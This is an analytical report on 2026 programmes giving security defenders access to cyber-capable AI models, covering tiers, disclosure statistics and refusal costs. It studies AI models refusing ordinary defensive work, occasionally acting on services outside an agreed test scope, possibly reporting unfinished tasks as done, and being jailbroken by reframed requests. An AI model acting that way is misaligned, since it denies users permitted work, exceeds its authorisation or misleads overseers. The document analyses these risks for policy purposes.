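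In August, Anthropic began giving more defenders results from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly. Customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product, can now have Mythos 5 scan their code, but they receive only its findings and suggested patches, and a person must approve each patch. Findings still reveal where the flaws are, so this arrangement is safest when the recipient owns the code.

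### Trusted Access for Cyber, Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI started its programme two months before Anthropic. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, set out a pilot based on users' identity and record of trust. The pilot was meant to let defenders do higher-risk work with fewer interruptions. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Members could not use the models to steal data, create or spread malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits.

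OpenAI then released a series of models trained for security work. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came a week after Glasswing and went to a limited number of organisations, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber followed, with a full version in June. In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided access into two tiers, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue supports a broad range of defensive work. Daybreak Red is for more specialised, closely supervised work, such as penetration testing, vulnerability research and checking whether an exploit works.

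On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research. It rated the model Critical and at first gave it only to selected customers in the Red tier. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on remote systems, while Astra, with the permissions of the Daybreak Blue tier, refused them all.

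A professional tester also needs a model that stays within the limits the client has agreed. OpenAI tested this by leaving an exploitable service outside the permitted scope. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The violation rate fell from about one test in 18 to about one in 1,400, but a tester who runs thousands of sessions a month would still want someone to review the logs.

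OpenAI sets conditions on users' accounts as well as on their work. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* lists identity checks, monitoring and additional account controls for Daybreak Red. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also limits high-risk tools to pre-approved network addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*.

Organisations without their own security team can use the models through a partner. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as the consultancies Accenture and KPMG and the security companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. The partner agrees the limits of each test with the customer and reviews the findings. The customer never gets direct access to the model. OpenAI says safeguards "can include" identity checks, defined scopes, logging and human oversight, depending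 on the work, so a customer would need to ask which apply to its contract.

### Who counts as a defender?

Anthropic first chose partners mainly by how many people depended on their software. OpenAI began with the user, asking who they were and what work they wanted to do. In October 2026 Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's method by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, and Glasswing's members moved into the new programme's top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

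| Anthropic's tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, building offensive tools, developing exploits | Organisations only | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank payment systems | Organisations only | 25 |

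All three tiers include Anthropic's most capable Mythos models, and in every tier Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access.

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small component of Clinicbook. She can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of her work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If approved, she can get help judging whether a reported flaw is real, but not with developing exploits in general. The firm that tests Clinicbook for its maker needs Red Team Access. If the firm is small and has no recognised accreditation, it must show that it registered at least a year ago, employs at least two certified testers and has recently done this kind of work. It needs separate approval to use the model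 for clients. A freelance tester with the same skills can't get Red Team Access, because Anthropic gives it only to organisations.

These rules favour evidence that Anthropic can verify independently, such as an entry in a public register. This makes lying harder, but such evidence shows how established applicants are more directly than whether they are honest. A well-funded state could probably set up a firm that passes, and a capable newcomer might have to wait a year.

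In 2025, Google staff used one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, to write patches, which people reviewed before sending them to open-source projects. Outside defenders received reports and patches without getting access to the agents. This approach avoids having to vet users, but it means Google decides which software to search.

### Wide or narrow access?

OpenAI argues for giving wide access to verified users because it expects many other capable models, including open-weight ones, to become available soon. It wants to equip large numbers of defenders before attackers can use those models.

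Anthropic agreed that access should eventually be broad, estimating in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. It started with about 50 partners because it thought that no company could yet stop the public from misusing such a model. The two companies' practices have since converged. Anthropic now accepts individuals in its lowest tier, and OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small group.

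The best evidence for wide access comes from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. According to Anthropic, companies using it through Claude Security had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks by May. Over a longer period, maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 vulnerabilities were, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that people who can change the code may achieve more with a good model than people who can only report flaws would with an excellent one.

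The companies in the example needed to find flaws and write patches, which carries less risk than building attacks, so their experience doesn't settle whether developers should give wide access to exploit development. A developer could offer help with finding and patching flaws widely and restrict help with building attacks, roughly as both AI developers now do.

### Flaws claimed, confirmed, disclosed and patched

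A single search for software flaws can produce four very different totals: the possible flaws the model flags, those someone confirms, those someone discloses to the maintainers, and those the maintainers patch. Headlines often report the first total. None of the four shows how many users have installed the patches.

Anthropic has published the fullest record, which covers its own search of open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) relays the May totals for disclosed and patched flaws in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for 2 November. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel is the closest equivalent. For that search, the table combines figures from ETV Bharat with the number of potential flaws in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* (2026).

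| Stage | Anthropic's search, 22 May | Anthropic's search, 2 November | OpenAI's Linux search, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 23,019 | 37,966 | 2,308 |
| Confirmed | 1,587 of 1,752 reviewed (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 1,724 reproduced by the model |
| Disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 | 304, all critical |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Some fixes still in progress |

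Between May and November, the share of disclosed flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched grew from 1,499 to 4,458. On average, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23 flaws. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some patches released without public notice, and some of the reports may be mistaken. Nearly two thirds of the disclosed flaws (3,225) went straight to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but that figure doesn't cover most of the reports that maintainers received.

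Anthropic also counts a flaw as confirmed if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. These are real flaws, but finding them protects few people.

The outside review by Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, was more sceptical. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined the records about five months after Glasswing began. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In May, the security firms rated 62.4% of Claude's high or critical findings as high or critical themselves. Roughly half to two thirds of the "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" may therefore keep that rating after human review.

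Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

The ledger partly addresses that complaint. When Anthropic logs a finding, it publishes a hash, which is a short code computed from the details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they produce the same code. This prevents Anthropic from quietly rewriting its findings, but it can't show that a finding was important or that the totals are right. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November, including the number of reported flaws, mainly because many turned out to be duplicates of its other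 findings.

Glasswing's partners, who keep separate records, had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software by May. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had patched, but it reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

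Results were very different in an earlier public contest, where no patch had to wait for a maintainer. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams' automated systems searched open-source programs containing planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of those, or 80%. They also found 18 real flaws. The contest showed that software could write working patches at scale, but the patches only had to pass the organisers' tests. In a real project, somebody has to read each patch, accept responsibility for it and release it.

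### Evidence from Firefox, Linux and curl

Mozilla's Firefox browser is the clearest success. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 more that were new to Mozilla, which rated them as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that the model had uncovered serious flaws and "helped us ship fixes to millions of users", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

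Accounts differ on how many of the 81 Firefox flaws Mozilla has patched. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites the news site CyberScoop as saying that the software's owners had patched everything OpenAI reported, in Linux as well as Firefox. Help Net Security says Mozilla had released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, and ETV Bharat says work continued on some of the Linux fixes. The more cautious accounts seem likelier, given how recently OpenAI had reported the flaws.

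The 81 flaws also suggest that one search is useful only for a limited time. Several generations of AI models had already helped to harden Firefox in 2026, and the next one still found dozens of serious problems. Even a well-run project will probably need access to each new generation before attackers get it.

OpenAI reported 948 working exploits for Linux, compared with 166 by GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, so the other 360 were already known. An exploit for a known flaw can still help defenders decide which of hundreds of old bugs to address first. ITPro describes the exploits as local, meaning they give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, so an intruder would first need another way to get in.

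The search cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. That is about $1,270 per exploit, which a large company could easily afford but a volunteer project could not.

The Linux maintainers' comments confirm a surge of AI-assisted work, though they don't verify OpenAI's totals. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, showed that the number of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities fixed per release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). Many people and models contributed to this rise, so the access programmes can't account for all of it. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". If this lasts, Linux may be escaping the backlog seen elsewhere. But Linux is unusual among open-source projects because large companies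 pay many of its developers.

The contrary example is the data-transfer program curl, in which Mythos reported five vulnerabilities. According to Garrity, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, confirmed one, of low severity, and judged that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. If about 90% of reports were valid in every project, the chance of only one in five being valid would be well under one in a thousand. So the rate must vary a lot between projects, or maintainers must apply a stricter standard than the firms that review findings for Anthropic.

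### The burden on maintainers

A report can take little effort to send, but the person who receives it must reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters, write a patch and check that the patch breaks nothing else. Open-source maintainers often do this work unpaid. Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports before Glasswing, and that some asked it to send its own reports more slowly.

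Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, so little can be inferred from it about those still waiting. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's reports, about 71%. Most projects therefore seem to be responding, but acknowledging a report takes much less work than fixing the flaw.

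Duplicate and delayed reports waste some of this effort. Many of Anthropic's reports described the same flaws as other reports it had sent, so maintainers may have investigated the same problem twice. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to pay for more of the work that follows the discovery of a flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme, started with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which engineers review findings before maintainers have to deal with them. OpenAI also now sends proposed patches with its Linux reports. Anthropic has created a $35 million fund for groups that help maintainers patch flaws and automate the work, though the fund pays in Claude credits.

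Credits help if a model can write a good patch and the maintainer mainly needs to check it, but they help less if a project is short of people trusted to approve changes. R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that finding and patching flaws quickly matters more than deciding who may use the best tools. The figures so far support its emphasis on patching, although restricted access can give maintainers more time to patch.

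### Who is left out?

Even the wider programmes reach a small share of the people who need help. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA. If Anthropic is right that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools, Daybreak reaches at most a few percent of them.

Money is becoming less of an obstacle. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview after the free credits ran out, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 for the latest version, which is 68% less. A lack of expertise is harder to fix. A doctors' surgery could pass an identity check and still have nobody who understands the results. Lawfare argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. OpenAI's partner scheme and Anthropic's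 output-only products have since provided part of such a plan, but the surgery must still buy a service or rely on Clinicbook's maker to have bought one.

Companies and public bodies outside the United States also face a political risk. Anthropic works with the US government on access to its top tier, and the June suspension of Mythos 5 showed that the government can interrupt access even for customers Anthropic has already approved. An electricity company in another country might reasonably hesitate to depend on a tool that US officials control.

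The selection also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models now gives security companies an advantage that used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure. A firm that can't get Daybreak Red may lose customers to a rival that can, regardless of which has better staff. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be a better place for large security projects of this kind. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, proposes that the US government lead a wider effort. Either arrangement could give rejected applicants someone other than the developer to appeal to, but public officials would also have to withstand lobbying, and a government might favour its own contractors.

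### What a stolen account would expose

Someone who steals an approved account gets whatever help that account permits, and the account's legitimate work helps hide the misuse. The danger depends heavily on the tier. The model available through a stolen Daybreak Blue account would probably refuse many offensive tasks, as Astra did on RemoteExploitBench, while a stolen Red account could give access to a model trained to complete them.

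Giving more organisations access makes at least one account theft more likely. If each approved organisation had an independent 0.5% chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 22% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.995^50), 63% with 200 and nearly 100% with 2,000. The 0.5% rate is invented, but this growing risk is one reason a developer might offer thousands of people a limited tier while keeping the most permissive one small.

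Anthropic's rules also limit how long a stolen credential would work and who could use it. In Defense Access, organisations must replace API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use static or long-lived keys. The higher tiers require stronger login checks, company-controlled devices and background checks. Anthropic's developer console enforces some of these rules, but for others Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they comply. If an organisation falsely claimed to carry out background checks, Anthropic might not find out until something went wrong.

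A member could also resell access by passing on requests for someone else. Anthropic forbids members to serve customers without separate approval, and for now approves only arrangements in which the customer can't prompt the model. OpenAI restricts access to its approved partners. Monitoring may detect a reseller whose requests suddenly cover dozens of unrelated companies, but it would be less likely to detect a penetration-testing firm reselling access, since such firms normally work for unrelated companies. Some organisations with an exemption from data retention can also use Anthropic's programme internally without leaving records of their conversations, which gives investigators less to examine.

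The records of flaws found may be more valuable to a thief than a stolen account, because an attacker with an account would still have to search for flaws. By November, Anthropic had reported 4,458 flaws that, as far as it knew, maintainers had not yet patched, and it held many more that it had confirmed but not reported. The programme's safeguards should therefore include protecting these records and reporting confirmed flaws quickly.

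### Have there been fewer successful attacks?

None of the published results shows a fall in successful attacks. According to ITPro, Google's threat intelligence group reported in October that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that the number being exploited had risen similarly. The NCSC also reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks.

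These trends don't show that the programmes failed, because attacks might have risen faster without them. Attackers' tools improved over the same months, and finding zero-days doesn't stop attacks that use leaked passwords. The programmes partly caused the rise in disclosures by finding more flaws. The rise in exploited flaws is more worrying, especially if defenders had disclosed many of these flaws but users had not yet patched them.

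Anthropic describes one prevented crime, in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The model helped by noticing suspicious activity, and nobody had to find or patch a software flaw. The case is therefore evidence for giving defenders good models generally, but little evidence of the value of finding zero-days before attackers do.

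Researchers could get better evidence by counting how often attackers later try to exploit flaws that the programmes found, and how many of the targeted systems had already installed the patch. Each attempt that a patch blocked would be an attack that the programme plausibly helped to prevent. Researchers could also compare software searched early with similar software searched months later. Several of Glasswing's partners monitor many customers' networks for attacks, so they may already have much of the data.

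## What do the controls cost security teams?

Safeguards also block people trying to protect a system. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol could stop legitimate defensive work, and Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. How much this hinders security teams depends mainly on which tasks the safeguards block and whether the people affected can get a less restricted model.

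### Three ordinary tasks

Suppose a maintainer of Clinicbook receives a report that any patient can read other patients' letters. She has forty other reports to deal with, so she asks a model for a script that checks the claim on a copy running on her own laptop. The classifier detects a request for code that fetches private medical records without permission, but it cannot determine that the target is her own laptop.

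The public version of GPT-6 Astra would stop her at this point, because it reviews code for security flaws but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. This hardly matters for Clinicbook, because she can read the code and add the missing check. But if she can't tell whether a reported flaw is real, she may spend a day fixing a harmless one while a report of a dangerous one waits.

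The second task is analysing malware. A contractor who maintains a surgery's computers finds an unfamiliar program on one of them. He pastes part of it into a model and asks how it hides, how it survives a restart and where it sends data. A criminal trying to improve the program could submit the same code and questions. If the classifier blocks the contractor, he loses time while the intruder may still be inside the network.

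Something like this apparently happened to Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Goller was commenting from outside Hugging Face, so his remark is weak evidence of exactly what went wrong.

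The third task is testing one's own network. The contractor gives a model some tools and asks it to list every service running on the surgery's network and try manufacturers' default passwords. A classifier that monitors actions detects connections to dozens of machines and a string of failed logins. The machines' addresses do little to show whose network it is, because private networks reuse the same ranges, and a printer at the surgery may have the same address as one at a bank. OpenAI gives testing live systems as an example of work that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses even with its classifiers switched off.

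Network tests also take a long time, so a mistaken flag can interrupt hours of work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop long-running tasks, including some unrelated to security, Axios reported.

### Why most blocks fall on honest users

The earlier calculation for exploit requests gives a similar result when applied to all of a developer's traffic. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The developer therefore blocks 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so about 4.5% of the blocked requests are malicious (950 / 20,930).

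Honest requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1 in this example, so even a small error rate on honest requests means that most blocked requests are honest. Catching every malicious request would raise the share of blocked requests that are malicious to only 4.8%. Cutting the error rate on honest requests from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 32%.

The classifier may do more good than harm even though most of the requests it blocks are honest. It wrongly blocks about 21 honest requests for each malicious one it stops. If each mistake wastes $50 of somebody's time, the mistakes cost about $1 million in total, or $1,050 per malicious request blocked. That is cheap if the block prevents a ransomware attack, but expensive if the sender would have failed anyway or rephrases the request and succeeds a minute later.

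The average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. Suppose security workers send 50,000 of the legitimate requests and receive 15,000 of the wrongful blocks. The classifier then blocks 30% of their legitimate requests but only about 0.5% of other users'. The developer could truthfully report an error rate of 2% while penetration testers found the model nearly unusable.

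Errors also add up over a long task. If an agent makes 20 requests and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). At 30% per request, at least one is almost certain.

### How verification changes the sum

Verifying users gives the developer information that the requests don't contain. Suppose security workers send 50,000 requests, and another 1,000 requests are malicious but resemble security work. The developer verifies the people who send 40,000 of the security workers' requests and switches off the classifier for them. Ten of the malicious requests also come through verified accounts, because somebody lied or stole a password.

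| Invented example | Nobody verified | Most security workers verified |
|---|---|---|
| Honest requests wrongly blocked | 19,980 | 7,980 |
| Malicious requests blocked | 950 | About 940 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Malicious share of unverified requests that resemble security work | 2% | 9% |

Verification prevents 12,000 wrongful blocks and lets through about ten more malicious requests. The benefit looks much larger than the added risk, although those ten could do more damage than most malicious requests if verified users also get a more capable model.

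In the last row, security workers who remain unverified still send 10,000 honest requests, and the classifier still blocks 3,000 of them. Because most of their honest colleagues have left the unverified group, criminals now make up a larger share of it. The developer therefore has more reason to tighten the rules for unverified users, including honest people who couldn't get approval.

Small teams are likely to be among those burdened by the controls. Individual members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme have had to use hardware security keys since 1 September 2026, which is a minor expense. The application paperwork takes longer, and a team that hasn't applied before an attack may not get approval in time to respond to it. A company with its own office can easily meet OpenAI's network restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber, but a freelancer who works from clients' buildings may find them inconvenient.

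Freelancers can't join Anthropic's exploit-development tier. Some independent researchers publish under a pseudonym, perhaps because a company has threatened to sue them, and they would have to trust the developer with their real name to pass an identity check.

OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. This should help a small water company, but it does less for a volunteer whose problem is qualifying for access rather than paying for it.

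Controls can exclude people altogether because of their nationality. The June order against foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but OpenAI and Anthropic normally don't offer their models in some countries, including China and Russia. The Linux kernel has many contributors in China, and when one of them finds and fixes a flaw, the fix protects servers everywhere. An AI developer may still have good reasons to refuse them its most permissive models, since it would struggle to verify them and a hostile state could pressure them to share what they found. But refusing them partly harms users in the developer's own country.

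### How often models refuse defensive work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

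The rates varied greatly by task:

| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (tightening its settings) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Hardening's place at the top of the list is surprising, because it is among the most defensive kinds of security work. But the task labels are rough, because software assigned them by searching for keywords.

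The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Avoiding these words would not have prevented most refusals, because the published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained them, and that those prompts accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from a prompt's overall meaning, but barely better than chance from attack-related words and claims of permission. The models seem to have learned to avoid a whole subject area that attackers and defenders share.

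The models refused students more often when their prompts claimed permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts containing phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of the rest. Rewriting the prompts to remove these phrases reduced the refusal rate to 13.7%. If the researchers rewrote and resubmitted only the refused prompts, part of that drop may be luck, because a model sometimes answers a question it has just refused. The models refused 50% of prompts that contained both a claim of permission and attack-related words, but the other percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

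A model may be right to treat a claim of permission as suspicious. Anyone can make one, and if attackers do so more often than defenders, the claim is evidence of an attack. Honest users then look more suspicious when they explain that they have permission. This is a reason to check permission outside the conversation, where lying is harder.

Another approach is to pay less attention to the user's story. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three frontier models that refused a request and then accepted the same request with a different introduction. It proposes judging a request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for such things, and how technically complex it is. Because of the fourth criterion, a model might answer a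 question that thousands of administrators ask every day even though a few criminals ask it too. The approach should make refusals more consistent, but it can't settle the Clinicbook case, because the maintainer and the thief would ask for the same script.

Campbell and colleagues used three models from 2024, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often current models refuse. Some of the prompts were also less clearly defensive than the overall description suggests. In one, a student who wanted to train competitors asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

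The software that counted refusals also made mistakes. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had counted 50%. They therefore regard their refusal rates as upper limits. But the researchers and the software agreed on 80% of the answers, which implies that the software wrongly flagged about 35 of the 100 answers it counted as refusals and missed about five refusals among the other 100. In the full set, the software flagged only 12.2% of answers. At the same error rates, the misses would roughly cancel out the false alarms, and the true rate would still be about 12% (0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05). The total may therefore be about right even if a third of the flagged answers were not refusals, but the comparisons between tasks are less reliable.

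The study also doesn't show how much refusals harmed anyone's defence. Each conversation had only one prompt, and a student who is refused can rephrase the prompt or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues are more worried about automated agents, which might fail to complete a step and still report the job as finished. They did not test agents, but the concern is reasonable as more security teams leave routine work to AI.

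### Refusals that developers intend

OpenAI has measured how often its newer models complete the most sensitive kinds of work, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login. OpenAI published these results in August 2026:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
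| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures aren't comparable with the student study. OpenAI chose requests that it mostly wants the public model to refuse, so the figures reflect its policy more than mistaken refusals. They do show how little the lower tier helps with this kind of work. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers, but approved defenders gained only half a percentage point because the model itself still refused nearly everything. A better classifier would not have helped them, so OpenAI had to train a separate model.

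The increase from 57.3% to 95.0% came after security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests. Even people OpenAI had already approved for the higher tier had therefore been losing a good deal of work. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, said the new model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI selected this testimonial, which doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals and how much from a more skilled model.

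### GPT-6.2's tighter defaults

Stricter safeguards can make a more capable model less useful to defenders. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, it tightened the default restrictions on higher-risk cyber requests. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions limit some legitimate vulnerability research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber tasks. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra exploits recent Chrome flaws better than its predecessor.

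OpenAI admits that the restrictions also interfere with work it means to permit, though Infobae gives no figure for how much.

OpenAI put stricter controls on the GPT-6.2 models mainly because they were skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. Another reason, according to the system card quoted by thezvi, was that they were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. A developer that can't make a model harder to jailbreak can have it refuse a wider range of requests, so that a successful jailbreak is less likely to reach anything dangerous. The model then also refuses honest users whose work falls within the added range. Better resistance to jailbreaks would therefore help defenders as well as hinder attackers, because the developer could restrict fewer requests.

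Defenders could apply to Daybreak for fewer restrictions, but at launch OpenAI planned to offer reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only to a smaller group separately approved for Daybreak Red. It said it would work on bringing the new models to the programme. Until then, members without that approval might do better with the older model. That is tolerable for a few months, as long as attackers don't have anything much better.

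### What practitioners object to

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and head of security at the security company Aisle, argues that restrictions slow defenders more than attackers. In an interview with Help Net Security, *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she acknowledges that a capable model can condense years of expertise into something many more people can use. She says restricting it can raise costs, slow the spread of new techniques and buy time, though it won't stop a determined state.

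She thinks this case fails in practice because defenders need the same offensive skills. She also thinks policymakers wrongly assume that attackers and defenders start from similar positions. Defenders are always short of people, time and tools, and they work within budgets and purchasing rules that constrain attackers much less. Large companies can make up for a missing tool by hiring more staff, but small firms and public bodies can't, even though they stand to gain most from AI that replaces scarce skills.

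In her view, policymakers should ask whether a tool helps defenders more than attackers overall, not whether it could help an attacker. She compares this with the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the US government weighs disclosing a flaw it has found against keeping it for its own use.

The developers accept more of this argument than the dispute might suggest. OpenAI says that giving defenders frontier models is crucial despite the risks, but that models with fewer safeguards are more dangerous because people may misuse them and the models may do things nobody asked for. Anthropic also wants access to become broad eventually. Both companies in effect weigh the total benefit, as Baloo asks, but separately for each kind of task and user.

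Baloo is right that small teams have the fewest alternatives, and her question is better than the one she criticises. Her claim that restrictions hurt defenders more is harder to accept, because nobody has measured the delay on both sides. Skilled attackers may lose little, but a restriction that keeps thousands of unskilled people from attacking could prevent a lot of harm. Her answer also depends on what else those people can use. Her employer would probably benefit from wider access to capable models, although that doesn't make her argument wrong.

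The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think the limits on the Daybreak Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI partly addresses this in its published description of the programme, which recommends Blue as a starting point for most defenders, including those who analyse malware, and tells those who need to develop exploits to apply for Red.

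That is a reasonable answer for the contractor who wants to know what a strange program does, and Goller, who mentioned Hugging Face's difficulties, thought Blue would close that gap. But it would do little for a researcher whom OpenAI has turned down for Red, since Blue completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI could help such people by adding a tier between the two, in which the model would develop exploits only inside a test environment run by OpenAI. The maintainer could then prove that her flaw was real without getting a script she could use elsewhere.

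### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments have tried to restrict offensive tools before, with mixed results. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls on systems for creating, delivering or communicating with "intrusion software", and on the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did so largely out of concern that companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

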